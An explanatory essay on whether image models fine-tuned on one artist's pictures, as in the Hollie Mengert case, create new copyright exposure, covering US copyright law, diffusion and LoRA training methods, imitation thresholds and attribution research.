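# Whether image models that learn one artist's style from a few pictures create new copyright exposure for working artists

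## The question and the background it needs

A text-to-image model generates pictures from written descriptions. Since September 2022, anyone with a few dozen pictures by one artist, and often far fewer, has been able to adapt such a model to produce new images in that artist's style. Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, learned of the practice the following month, when friends and fans told her that a stranger had done it with her work. Her case raises a question that artists and lawyers still dispute. Does a model adapted to one artist leave that artist worse off, legally and in income, than a general model trained on many people's pictures? And how much of the harm can copyright remedy?

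### The Mengert model

The stranger was Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada who used the name MysteryInc152 on Reddit. Andy Baio interviewed both Kalu and Mengert for *Invasive Diffusion* (2022). Kalu wanted to make comic books with Stable Diffusion, a free image model released that August, but could not get it to produce a consistent comic style. He did not know Mengert's work, but another Reddit user was trying to adapt the model to it, with poor results. Kalu helped by improving the set of pictures, which in the end contained 32 of her illustrations. He ran the training for about two and a half hours on a rented graphics processor and paid less than two dollars. He announced the result on Reddit on 22 October 2022 (Sobel, *Elements of Style*, 2024) and released it under an open licence.

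Kalu used a technique called DreamBooth to fine-tune an existing model, that is, to train it further on a small chosen set of pictures. To get Mengert's style, a user added the phrase "holliemengert artstyle" to the description of the picture.

Mengert told Baio that it felt invasive to find her name on a tool nobody had asked her about, and that she would have refused permission. She could not have given it for the whole set anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House own many of the pictures, which she made for them. She also doubted that the model imitated her well. It had picked up brush textures, colours and some shapes, which she called "the most surface-level area of art", and in her view those are not what gets an illustrator hired. She thought people connect with characters, and she did not recognise her own decisions in the model's characters, which made the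 use of her name worse.

Kalu believed he had done nothing unlawful. He told Baio that nobody can copyright a style and that a court would probably call the training fair use. When Baio passed on Mengert's reaction, Kalu said he had used her name to avoid hiding her influence. Within minutes he renamed the project Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. But the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, still gave "holliemengert artstyle" as the correct phrase. About two years after the upload, the file list of *Illustration-Diffusion*, under Kalu's account ogkalu, still included hollie-mengert.ckpt. Two days after the renaming, he released another model, this time trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

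### What a text-to-image model is

Stable Diffusion and its rivals are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random. In training, developers repeatedly give the network captioned pictures, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. Models like Stable Diffusion are trained to remove random noise that developers have added to a picture, using the caption as a guide. Once trained, the network can start from pure noise and a new caption and produce a new picture. Training takes a great many examples. LAION, the organisation whose collections Stable Diffusion's developers used, offers one of 5.85 billion captioned pictures. The result is a file of numbers, about four gigabytes for Stable Diffusion, and anyone who has the file can run it, share it or train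 it further. A general model like this is called a base model. A single-artist model is a base model that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, on one artist's works.

### The two halves of the argument

In the Reddit thread under his post, Kalu wrote that the line between fine-tuning on a living artist and using Stable Diffusion unmodified was arbitrary, and that anyone who used the program at all was helping to destroy the existing industry. But he conceded to Baio that such fine-tuning was different, because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

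His concession summarizes the argument. Developers train a base model on so many works by so many people that nobody can trace a given image to one of them, so no single artist has much of a claim. But a single-artist model gets its distinctive look from one identifiable body of work, so that artist does have a claim. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey drew a similar line in 2021. Sobel quotes their view that copyright does not restrict the activities fundamental to learning, and their remark that fair use "is unlikely to save" a system whose purpose and effect is to produce work like a particular artist's.

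The most common artist made up a far larger share of Kalu's set than of Stable Diffusion's training data. Sobel reports a count of the artists in a sample of about twelve million pictures from that data. The painter Thomas Kinkade appeared most often, with 9,268 images, or fewer than one in a thousand. In Kalu's set, all 32 images were by Mengert.

The original Stable Diffusion could already imitate artists whose work was plentiful in its training data, so a user might need only to type a famous painter's name. This is called name prompting, and it involves no further training. Baio found that the model could not do the same for people who rarely appeared in its training data, including himself. Fine-tuning removed whatever protection obscurity had given them. *AnyPattern* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that imitating an artist can take as few as five artworks and cost less than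 a dollar. The 1,503 small add-on files in fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs*, some made from about five images each, suggest that the practice has become routine, though the collection also covers styles from the maker's own AI images. The artists with the most to lose are probably those good enough that somebody wants to imitate them but not famous enough for the base model to do it without fine-tuning.

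The other half has a different weakness, because a single-artist model is still largely the base model it was built on. Stable Diffusion could already draw a princess or a forest before it was trained on Mengert's 32 illustrations. The images users get by typing her name therefore draw partly on her work and to a large extent on the work of people nobody can identify.

Even if everyone agrees that a model draws on one artist, that does not settle whether the person who made the model, or the person using it, took anything the artist has a legal right to withhold.

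### Exposure and remedy

An artist's exposure is the loss she may suffer through imitation: commissions that go to someone using the model, unpaid licence fees, lower prices, and her name on pictures she would never have signed. The loss a court will compensate is usually smaller. A rival illustrator who studies Mengert's portfolio and learns to paint with her palette, for example, may take work from her without owing her anything.

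Artists describe the loss as real. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) quotes one creator's comment that AI tools were "actively threatening my ability to get jobs in my field". Wang and colleagues argue that an artist's style takes years of effort and is a critical part of her livelihood, so a model that reproduces it without payment makes it harder for her to find buyers. Neither the creator's testimony nor Wang and colleagues' inference measures how many jobs artists have lost.

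The person who loses commissions may not be the person with the legal claim. Mengert's clients own the copyright in many of the pictures in Kalu's set. If copying a Disney illustration was unlawful, Disney has the claim, even though Mengert is the one who loses any commissions that go elsewhere as a result. An owner can also have a sound claim over an unlicensed copy without having lost any customers.

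### The copyright rules

Section 106 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code gives copyright owners several exclusive rights. The two that matter most for image models are the rights to reproduce a work and to prepare derivative works based on it, which roughly means adapting it. Owners also have exclusive rights to distribute and display the work publicly, which become relevant once someone posts a picture.

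The House committee report on the statute, which the Code prints beside the section, explains that a person can infringe the reproduction right "by imitation or simulation" as well as by exact duplication, and that even a work that departs widely from the original infringes if it takes the author's expression and not merely the author's ideas. A work infringes the right over derivative works only if it incorporates some portion of the original. The committee says a musical composition inspired by a novel, for example, would not normally infringe.

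The line between ideas and expression comes from section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* (2001), which denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". Copyright covers expression, meaning the particular creative choices in a work. A girl talking to a fox in a wood is an idea, and any illustrator may draw that scene. The pose, framing and fall of light in one illustrator's drawing are expression, at least in combination.

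The statutory list does not include the word "style." People who say nobody can copyright a style are treating style as an idea. Sobel thinks this is wrong for some of what people call style, and the disagreement matters a great deal to someone in Mengert's position.

To win an infringement case, an owner must prove that she has a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. The copying requirement has two parts. Actual copying means that the defendant worked from the plaintiff's picture and did not arrive at the same image independently. Substantial similarity means that the resulting work shares enough protected expression with the original to infringe.

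The two-part argument matters here, but less than it may seem. Actual copying is easy to prove against the maker of a single-artist model. Kalu states in his own description that he trained the model on Mengert's work, whereas an artist who suspects the developers of a base model has to find her pictures among billions. But such an admission does not help prove substantial similarity, which a court decides by comparing the pictures.

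A defendant who has copied protected expression may still have a defence in fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. The defendant has to prove it. Section 107 tells courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial (courts also look at whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original);
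2. the nature of the copyrighted work, where a painting generally gets stronger protection than a table of facts;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was, in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh these factors together, without a formula. The answer can also differ from one use to the next, which gives the two-part argument some legal basis. One group of commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office that a fine-tuned model might call for a substantively different fair use analysis even if its base model infringed nothing. The Office agreed that different uses during development need separate consideration, but its report is a pre-publication version and does not bind courts.

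### Where copying may occur

An artist's pictures may be copied during training, in the model file and in the output, and the artist's copyright claim can be strong for one of these copies and hopeless for another.

Training copies are the clearest case. Developers must download a picture before they can train on it, and they usually copy it again as they convert, filter and move their files and feed them to the network in batches. These are copies of entire works, so there is little room to argue about similarity. The U.S. Copyright Office's view is that discarding the copies afterwards makes no difference to the infringement analysis. The argument over a set like Kalu's is therefore almost entirely about fair use.

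The model file is a harder case, because whether it counts as a copy depends on what the training left in it. Kalu made the common argument to Baio that the file cannot contain the images, since over 100 terabytes of them went into four gigabytes. At a ratio of about 25,000 to one, that is persuasive for a base model's training set as a whole, but it does not rule out exceptions, and the Copyright Office cites one. When a user typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into an image model, the output was nearly identical to a portrait in the training data, which can only have come from the weights. The Office concludes that a file infringes if it retains substantial protected expression, in which case people who only download it and pass it on may infringe as well. Copying a file that retains no protected expression does not infringe.

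Kalu's arithmetic is also much weaker for the model he actually made, because four gigabytes is ample room for 32 pictures. The file size no longer rules out that his fine-tuning stored some of them, though that doesn't prove it stored any.

A court would have to compare each output, meaning each picture a user generates, with particular works by the artist. The Office considers near-exact replicas likely to infringe. Sobel instead describes Kalu's sample images as new compositions that share an overall look with Mengert's illustrations, a resemblance he thinks can sometimes infringe. If it does not, the pictures that might compete with Mengert for a commission are lawful. Her strongest remaining claim, to the extent that it belongs to her and not her clients, would then concern the 32 training copies, which customers never see.

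## How a model learns one artist's style from a few images

Kalu needed copies of Mengert's illustrations because image models learn by rebuilding particular pictures over and over. The network picks up a style as a by-product of this rebuilding, without being given a description of it. Methods vary a good deal in how many pictures they need and in what remains of those pictures afterwards.

### Training by removing noise

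In each training step, the program takes a captioned picture, picks a noise level at random and mixes that much random noise into the picture. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the weights. Then it moves on to another picture, or to the same picture with different noise.

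Let x be the picture, ε the noise, c the caption and t the noise level. The noisy picture is

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise level rises. At a low noise level xₜ is nearly all picture, and at a high one it is nearly all noise. Training searches for the weights that give the smallest value of

loss = average of ‖ε − f(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Here f is the network. The bars and square mean that the program squares the error at every position in the picture and adds up the results. The average is over all the pictures, noise levels and random draws of noise.

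A network can only estimate the noise in a picture accurately if its weights hold a lot of information about how pictures tend to look. When noise hides most of the picture and the caption reads "a fox in a wood", the network needs a good estimate of what a fox in a wood looks like to separate the noise from the picture. The same information lets the trained network generate a picture from pure noise, with the program removing the estimated noise a little at a time.

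Many newer models use a variant called flow matching. Duan and Chen (2026), in *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward*, use it with three current base models. The mixture is simpler, xₜ = (1 − t) · ε + t · x, with t running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean picture), and the network estimates the direction from noise to picture:

loss = average of ‖f(xₜ, t, c) − (x − ε)‖²

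Suppose one point in the picture has the value 0.8 and the noise there is −0.4. Halfway between the noise and the picture, the network receives 0.2 and should output 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. An estimate of 1.0 would add 0.04 to the loss.

Most of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, rather than on its pixels. A separate small network makes the latent and can turn it back into a close likeness of the picture.

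Neither formula contains anything about style. Fine-tuning uses the same loss on a smaller set, so if the set is 30 illustrations by one person, the weights shift toward whatever helps rebuild those 30 illustrations. That includes the palette and brush texture they all share, but it can also include the pose of a character in just one of them. If training goes on too long or the pictures are too alike, the model starts reproducing features of individual pictures, which engineers call overfitting. The person running the training has to prevent this. *FLUX.2 Klein Training*, a guide from Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, advises using varied poses and angles and tells users to watch sample outputs for overfitting.

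### Name prompting and the imitation threshold

Prompting with an artist's name works when the base model's training set includes enough pictures captioned with that name. Press reports in 2024 put the threshold at about 200 pictures. PetaPixel's *AI Can Reproduce Popular Artworks When Trained on Just 200 Images* (2024) added that as few as 112 might be enough to capture Van Gogh's brushstrokes.

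*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024), the research behind those reports, estimates the "imitation threshold", the smallest number of training pictures from which a base model can produce new images with a recognisable style. It did not measure the reproduction of artworks. The figure of 112 is an estimate for a set of 400 classical artists on two versions of Stable Diffusion, not for Van Gogh, who has about 213,000 pictures in the data. Verma and colleagues say their method cannot give a threshold for any single artist.

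The ideal experiment would train the same model repeatedly with different numbers of one artist's pictures, but researchers estimated that this could cost ten million dollars. Instead, they compared artists who already appeared in the training data at different frequencies. They searched the captions for each artist's name and used an image classifier to discard pictures that did not show the artist's style. They then generated 1,000 images per artist from five prompts and scored how closely those images matched the artist's real ones. After sorting the artists from rarest to most common, they used a statistical program to find where the scores jumped.

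The final version of *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) puts the threshold for art styles between 208 and 416 pictures, depending on the model and the set of artists. For classical artists on Stable Diffusion 1.1, it gives 304, while the preprint gave 112 for the same model and training data. The two versions score similarity differently, and the later one also averages over 1,000 resamplings of the artists. Because the estimate nearly tripled when the method changed, it supports no figure more exact than "a few hundred."

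There is some support for that rough threshold. Only one art expert checked it, rating generated images for 20 styles, half above the threshold and half below, and agreeing with the estimate in 95 percent of cases. Some apparent exceptions were counting errors. The model imitated the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa well even though only 19 pictures appear under his full name, because 15,850 more appear under "Mossa".

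The assumption that other artists' pictures do not affect the result is a harder problem. A model learns much the same look from pictures by a famous painter's followers and copyists, so counting only the painter's own works may understate what the model learned from. The researchers also tested only models with public training data, and the newest model was Stable Diffusion 2.1. When developers keep their training data private, outsiders cannot count an artist's pictures in it.

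The number concerns base models and is a poor guide to how many pictures a person needs for fine-tuning. When Verma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on concepts it had never seen, it needed about 250 images, close to their estimate for ordinary training, but Kalu used 32. The most likely explanation is repetition. Black Forest Labs recommends 1,500 to 2,500 steps for a style, so with 15 to 40 pictures and one picture per step, the network trains on each picture roughly 40 to 170 times. The developers of a base model have billions of pictures to train on and cannot repeat one illustrator's work that often.

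An artist with 100 pictures online therefore probably has too few for these models to imitate the artist's style when prompted by name, but has more than enough for someone to fine-tune a model on.

### Teaching the model a new word

The first methods for adapting an image model to a handful of pictures appeared in 2022. Textual inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word*, changes the least. An image model's text encoder turns each word of a caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. Textual inversion leaves the model unchanged and searches for the embedding of a new, made-up word. Given three to five pictures, it uses the loss described above to adjust that embedding until "a photo of" followed by the new word leads the model to rebuild them.

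In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, such a word is an embedding of 768 numbers. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432, so the word can hardly contain the picture. Instead, it directs the model towards something it could already draw, so it cannot capture a look that the base model is unable to produce. Duan and Chen observe that changing the model's weights can capture the overall look of a style more faithfully than a single embedding.

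### Changing the weights

DreamBooth, the technique Kalu used, goes further and changes the network itself. Ruiz, Li and colleagues designed it for subjects such as a particular dog (*DreamBooth*, 2022). According to the survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), the model trains on three to five pictures of the subject, each paired with a phrase like "a [V] dog", and learns to associate the unique identifier [V] with that subject. An optional second term in the loss trains the model to keep reproducing pictures of ordinary dogs that it generated before the fine-tuning, so that it doesn't turn every dog into that one.

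The result is a complete altered model. Anyone who wanted Kalu's version had to download the entire file.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it for language models, and image modellers took it up. A network keeps its weights in large tables called matrices. One with 768 rows and 768 columns holds 589,824 numbers, and full fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA freezes that matrix, W, and trains two thin ones: B, with 768 rows and 4 columns, and A, with 4 rows and 768 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as W, and the program adds the two:

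W′ = W + α · B · A

The matrices B and A hold 3,072 numbers each, or 6,144 together, about 1 percent of the 589,824 in the full weight matrix. The rank of 4 limits how complicated the change can be, because every row of the update is a mixture of the same four rows of A. The factor α sets how strongly the update applies.

The proportion is smaller still in a full-sized model. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) adapts a base model to the style of Alphonse Mucha, the Czech art nouveau painter, at rank 4. The script trains 4,669,440 numbers out of about 11.9 billion, or 0.04 percent. The proportion is lower because FLUX's matrices are larger than the one above and the script adapts only some of them. At two bytes a number, the update is about nine megabytes. Black Forest Labs says LoRA files are usually 10 to 200 megabytes, while the weights of the small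 FLUX model it recommends to most users are about 13 gigabytes. The smaller LoRA files would fit in an email attachment, and people who already have the base model need nothing else. According to *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025), LoRA remains the most widely used way to fine-tune models like Stable Diffusion.

LoRA also bears on the argument that an artist's contribution to a single-artist model is easier to identify. The update learned from the artist's pictures is stored in a separate file from the base model, so a user can generate one image with the LoRA and another without it, using the same prompt and starting noise. fal's *Training FLUX.2 LoRAs* recommends this test for checking that the training worked. The difference between the two images is the effect of training on that artist's pictures, but it doesn't come from the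 artist's work alone, because the update does nothing without the base model.

The file may hold more than style. The maker of *art lora flux1 dev*, a style LoRA on Hugging Face, found that it was too weak at a strength of 0.6 and worked best at 1.0, but that subjects and poses from the training pictures started to reappear at 1.1 and above. This is one person's observation about one file, but it is consistent with the loss, since the network was trained on whole pictures. The user controls the strength setting, so a file that produces only a general likeness for one user may reproduce parts of the artist's compositions for another.

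### Captions and trigger words

The captions on the training pictures affect what the model learns. Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes*, a guide by a Black Forest Labs employee, tells users to describe what each picture shows and never to mention the style. Each caption opens with an invented word, such as "SPR1TE8". If the caption already describes the subject, such as a knight with a sword, the model mostly learns the look. Batifol warns that if the caption names the style, the model comes to depend on that word. However, fal, a company that runs image models for paying customers, gives an example caption that includes the phrase "digital oil painting style".

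Fine-tuning therefore does not technically require the artist's name, whereas name prompting does, because the name is the only link between the request and the artist's pictures. Kalu could have replaced "holliemengert artstyle" with any unusual string of letters and got much the same model.

### Reference pictures and predicted LoRAs

A user can also give the model a reference picture instead of training it. In systems such as IP-Adapter, an image encoder turns the picture into features, which the generator uses alongside the text. Developers train the part that connects the encoder to the generator once, and it then accepts any picture. Some current models have this feature built in. RunComfy's *FLUX.2 [dev] LoRA Training Guide with Ostris AI Toolkit* describes one that takes one or several reference pictures directly.

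Adapters have trouble separating style from content. Duan and Chen tested several on 1,000 cases, each with a prompt and four reference pictures in one style. IP-Adapter scored 6.7 for matching the prompt, while the better systems scored above 30, because it copied the content of the reference pictures and largely ignored the prompt. Other adapters followed the prompt but reproduced the style weakly.

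Duan and Chen's own system, i2L, combines the two approaches. It takes one or more pictures and outputs the B and A matrices of a LoRA in a single pass, without any training on the artist. Duan and Chen trained it beforehand, for about seven days on eight data-centre graphics processors for each base model. They used about a million examples in which the reference and target pictures shared a style but showed different things, so copying the references' content did not help. On two of the three base models, i2L scored higher for style than every rival while still following the prompt. On the third, several rivals scored higher for style.

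Those scores come from automatic measures on test cases drawn from the same collection as the training examples. They do not show that i2L can capture a working illustrator's style from one picture, especially the character design, which Mengert thought mattered most. But i2L removes the step that took Kalu two and a half hours, and it still produces a file that people can store and share.

### Pictures, time and money

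Ordinary LoRA training is already quick and cheap. According to Batifol's guide, it takes 15 to 40 pictures and about an hour on a high-end consumer graphics card. Renting the card for that long costs roughly 50 cents. His companion page, *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B*, suggests about 20 pictures and 30 minutes. Hugging Face's Mucha run took 41 minutes on the same kind of card, and the company estimates about four hours on a free Google service. AWS's *FLUX.2 Klein LoRA fine-tuning and image generation*, an example for Amazon's cloud customers, lists a training time of 15 to 45 minutes.

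Hosted services cost more but require less skill. The user uploads the pictures in one compressed folder and gets back a LoRA file. fal's *FLUX 2 Trainer* costs $6.40 for 1,000 steps and recommends at least ten pictures. fal's *krea 2 trainer* costs $2.80 for the same number of steps. The form for the FLUX.2 trainer has fields for the pictures, the number of steps and a default caption, but none for the owner's permission. Batifol does tell users to collect their own art, licensed photos or public-domain works.

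Kalu paid less than two dollars for training in 2022, so price has hardly mattered since the beginning. More people can now imitate an artist's style because they no longer have to run a training script, as Kalu did. In 2026, a user can upload a folder of images to a website or choose a finished LoRA from a menu.

### What each route copies

The methods differ in who copies the artist's pictures, how many they copy and how long the copies last. In the table, "working copies" are the versions a program holds in memory while it runs, such as latents. Hugging Face's script, for example, compresses every training picture into a latent at the start and keeps all the latents until the run ends.

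| Route | Pictures that someone gathers | Working copies | What stays in a file | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name prompting | None at the time of use. The base model's developers downloaded them earlier, with billions of others | None of the artist's pictures at the time of use. The developers made theirs during the original training | The base model's weights, unchanged | New images. Near-copies are possible, especially of pictures that the training set repeats |
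| Textual inversion | Three to five, on the trainer's disk until someone deletes them | Compressed and noisy versions, for the length of the run | One new word, as a short list of numbers | New images, within what the base model can already draw |
| DreamBooth | Three to five in the original method, 32 in Kalu's case, on disk until someone deletes them | The same, for the length of the run | A complete altered model, several gigabytes | New images. Overfitting can bring back training pictures |
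| LoRA | Usually 15 to 40, on the trainer's disk or a hosting company's servers until someone deletes them | The same, for between 15 minutes and a few hours | A separate file, usually 10 to 200 megabytes | New images. High strength can bring back subjects and poses |
| Predicted LoRA (i2L) | One or a few, supplied by the user | Encoded versions, for a single pass | A separate LoRA file | New images in the predicted style |
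| Reference picture | One or a few, supplied by the user for each job | Encoded versions, while the image generates | Nothing new | New images. Content from the reference can leak in |

In every method except name prompting, someone chooses pictures by the artist and copies them whole. The trainer does this once, however many people use the result. Someone who downloads a finished LoRA can make thousands of images without ever having one of the artist's pictures. They copy only the LoRA file, which may or may not legally count as a copy of the pictures. After Hugging Face published its Mucha tutorial, another user followed it and released *LoRA for FLUX.1-Dev*, which imitates the French illustrator George Barbier. Both artists died before the Second World War, so most of their work is out of copyright, but the procedure would be the same for a living illustrator.

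Newer methods also make it harder for artists to base a claim on the training copies. With a reference picture or a predicted LoRA, the copying may amount to one upload that the service holds briefly, and the uploader may be a customer with no public profile and no model page naming the artist.

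## Whether an image can be traced back to one artist

The case for treating single-artist models differently depends on the factual claim that anyone can trace their images to the artist whose pictures they were trained on, while no one can trace a base model's images to one artist. The number of training pictures seems to confirm this. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from roughly 600 million pictures in its last stage of training. If all 32 of Mengert's illustrations had been among them, they would have made up about one picture in 19 million. Kalu's fine-tuning set contained only those 32 illustrations.

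### Share of the data and influence on the image

That count measures Mengert's share of the training data, not her influence on a particular image, which depends on the prompt. Van Gogh's pictures are a tiny fraction of the billions in Stable Diffusion's training data, but they largely determine the look of an image when a user types his name. They have almost no effect when the user asks for a photograph of a bicycle. In Kalu's model, Mengert's share overstates her influence, because her pictures were the whole fine-tuning set but much of each image still came from the base model.

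Researchers who try to find the training pictures behind a given output, a field called data attribution, usually define influence by removal. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) defines training pictures as influential for an image if the model could not generate that image without them. By this definition Mengert's 32 pictures are highly influential as a group, because without them the model is ordinary Stable Diffusion, which could not imitate her. Removing just one would probably change very little, since the other 31 have much the same palette and brushwork. The base model's training pictures are also influential as a group, because without them the network could not draw at all.

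The artist's pictures and the base model's training pictures can both be indispensable to the same image, so influence in this sense does not divide into shares that add up to 100 percent. Some researchers do divide the credit, by averaging a picture's effect over many models that they retrain on random subsets of the data, but this takes too much computation to be practical for a large image model.

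Even finding the most influential pictures is expensive. One of the better methods, attribution by unlearning, works backwards from the generated image. It adjusts the model until the model forgets that image, then checks which training pictures the model has become worse at rebuilding:

score of a training picture = its loss after the forgetting − its loss before

A high score means that a training picture strongly influenced the generated image. The improved version that Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues use takes about two hours per generated image with a training set of 100,000 pictures. At that speed, searching 600 million pictures would take around 500 days per generated image.

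Their own method takes a few seconds. They used the slow method to rank training pictures for about 5,000 generated images, then trained a network to predict those rankings, so that a quick similarity search can replace the slow calculation. On a small model with 100,000 training pictures, they also tested the rankings directly by removing the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 top-ranked pictures for an image, retraining the model from scratch and measuring how much worse it became at reproducing that image. Repeating this on Stable Diffusion would have taken too much computation, so they only checked how well the fast method predicts the slow one's rankings on that model.

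An artist could not easily use either method against a company. Both need the training pictures, which developers of closed models do not publish. Both also only rank pictures, so they could not show that, for example, 12 percent of an image came from Mengert's work.

### A base model that had never seen a painting

A more direct approach is to control the base model's training data. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2025) trained a base model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on photographs alone. They started with a public collection of camera pictures and removed those with words such as "painting" or "sketch" in their captions, then those that an image-recognition model scored as close to such words. About 9.1 million pictures remained. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 of them and found 71 that contained some art. More than half of that art was sculpture, and none of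 it was a painting. At that rate, the training set still contained about 65,000 pictures with a statue, a logo or something similar. By the same filter's estimate, about 191 million of the pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4's last training stage were artworks.

Blank Canvas Diffusion had learned very little about art. When the researchers prompted it for famous paintings, its images had no recognisable style. Textual inversion can only direct a model towards something it can already produce. It reproduced Van Gogh's style with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not with Blank Canvas Diffusion.

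Ren and colleagues then trained a LoRA, which they call an Art Adapter, for each of 17 artists, including Van Gogh, Picasso, Hokusai and Warhol. Each adapter learned from between 9 and 50 paintings, 22 on average, which they chose for their consistent colour, brushwork and content. The loss had two parts:

loss = ‖f′(xₜ, t, c\*) − ε‖² + 50 · ‖f′(xₜ, t, c) − f(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Here f is the base model and f′ is the same model with the adapter. The caption c describes what the painting shows, and c\* is the same caption followed by a phrase like "in the style of V\* art". The first part is the ordinary denoising loss. The second penalises the adapter for changing the model's output when the caption lacks the style phrase, so that the network associates the style with that phrase. In one test, leaving out the second part lowered the style similarity score from 0.29 to 0.14.

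In the Blank Canvas Diffusion study, crowdworkers saw three works by an artist and two generated images, and chose the image that was closer in style. After careless workers were screened out, 2,242 answers from 42 people remained. For new images, 76.2 percent preferred Blank Canvas Diffusion with its adapter to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the artist's name in the prompt. This mostly shows that fine-tuning matches a style better than prompting with a name does, rather than that a model can do without art.

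The more informative comparison put the same kind of adapter on both base models, but for a different task, restyling an existing picture. Preferences split almost evenly, with 52.6 percent favoring the version built on photographs, so Stable Diffusion's millions of artworks gave the adapter little or no advantage. The artworks did help StyleAligned, which copies the look of one reference picture without fine-tuning. Only 34.8 percent preferred the photograph-based adapter to StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion, but 67 percent preferred it to StyleAligned on Blank Canvas Diffusion.

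The preprint version of *Opt-In Art* adds a more controlled experiment with two small models, one trained on 100,000 pictures from the collection before filtering and the other on 100,000 from the filtered collection. The adapters scored 0.32 and 0.35 for style, so the art made no clear difference. But even before filtering, only about 3 percent of the pictures contained art, compared with about a third for Stable Diffusion, so the experiment could not have detected much of an effect.

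Ren and colleagues also trained an adapter on 11 works by the artist Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the output. Kenny thought the compositions were weak but said, "I see me in them, yes, very strongly." He expected his acquaintances to take the images for his if someone posted them online. Mengert, by contrast, saw only surface features of her work in Kalu's model. The difference may lie in the art itself, since Kenny mentioned the gradation of his landscapes and shapes, which a model can pick up more easily than the way an illustrator designs a character.

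The researchers used an earlier attribution method, developed by some of the same people as the fast one, to find the training pictures behind several of the adapters' images. For an image in the style of Picasso, the top five results were all Picasso paintings. For a Matisse-style image and a Lichtenstein-style house with a swimming pool, the top five were all ordinary photographs.

This is weak evidence about how much the artist contributed, because the researchers show only a handful of examples and the method ranks pictures by similarity, which approximates influence. A photograph of a house probably ranks high because the generated image also shows a house. The photograph helps explain the house and the pool but not the comic-book look.

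The experiment as a whole is stronger evidence than the attribution scores. Blank Canvas Diffusion was trained on almost no art, yet a LoRA could still teach it a style from a few dozen paintings or fewer. This weakens the argument that base models are harmless to individual artists because they train on so much art by other people. An artist gets little protection from being a tiny part of a base model's training data, or even from being left out of it, once someone else has a small set of her pictures.

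Blank Canvas Diffusion could not produce a painterly style before the adapter was added, so the style must have come almost entirely from the selected paintings. This strengthens the claim that a single-artist model draws on that artist, and weakens the objection that its images depend on many other artists. But the objects and scenes in the images still came largely from photographs, and photographers own copyrights too. The experiment also doesn't show that the style belonged to one painter, because the crowdworkers only compared two imitations of the same artist. They never had to tell a Monet imitation from an imitation of another Impressionist.

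### Whether the style is distinctive

A style can be traced to one artist only if it differs from everyone else's. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) propose that an artist has a distinct style if a program can consistently pick out their works from those of hundreds of other artists. Their tool, ArtSavant, uses about 91,000 works by 372 artists from the online collection WikiArt, with at least 100 works by each.

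A small classifier, trained on 80 percent of the works and tested on the rest, named the right artist for 72.8 percent of individual pictures. It recognised 89.3 percent of the artists when judged by majority vote across each artist's test pictures. The artists it missed tended to paint very much like somebody else. Palma il Giovane, for instance, is hard to tell from other Italian Renaissance painters.

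The classifier doesn't show why it matched a picture to an artist, which would be a problem in court, so ArtSavant includes a second method that does. It labels each picture with terms from a list of 260, covering features such as colour, shape and brushwork, and looks for combinations that recur in only one artist's work. It found such combinations, although no single term was unique to one artist. This method named the right artist only 61.6 percent of the time. The labels are also open to dispute, since three people judging whether a term fitted a picture all agreed in only 51 percent of cases.

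Moayeri and colleagues then prompted three models, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney, with the titles of each artist's works and the artist's name. On average, the classifier assigned at least half of the images to the right person for 20.2 percent of the artists. Sixteen artists scored above 75 percent. Most were as famous as Van Gogh and Monet, but they included the living artist Jacek Yerka. When the researchers requested 1,500 of Van Gogh's works by title, few of the images came close to duplicating the originals, though his style appeared throughout.

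The finding that about 20 percent of artists are at risk applies only to prolific artists and to older models prompted with an artist's name. It does not cover fine-tuning, which someone could presumably use to imitate many more artists. For many of the other 80 percent, a model fine-tuned on their work alone would produce imitations that the base model could not.

Name prompting may also have become less effective. When Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) tried to build a test set with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux for *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, they found that an artist's name often had little or no effect on the style. They suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and note that users might still get the style by describing it.

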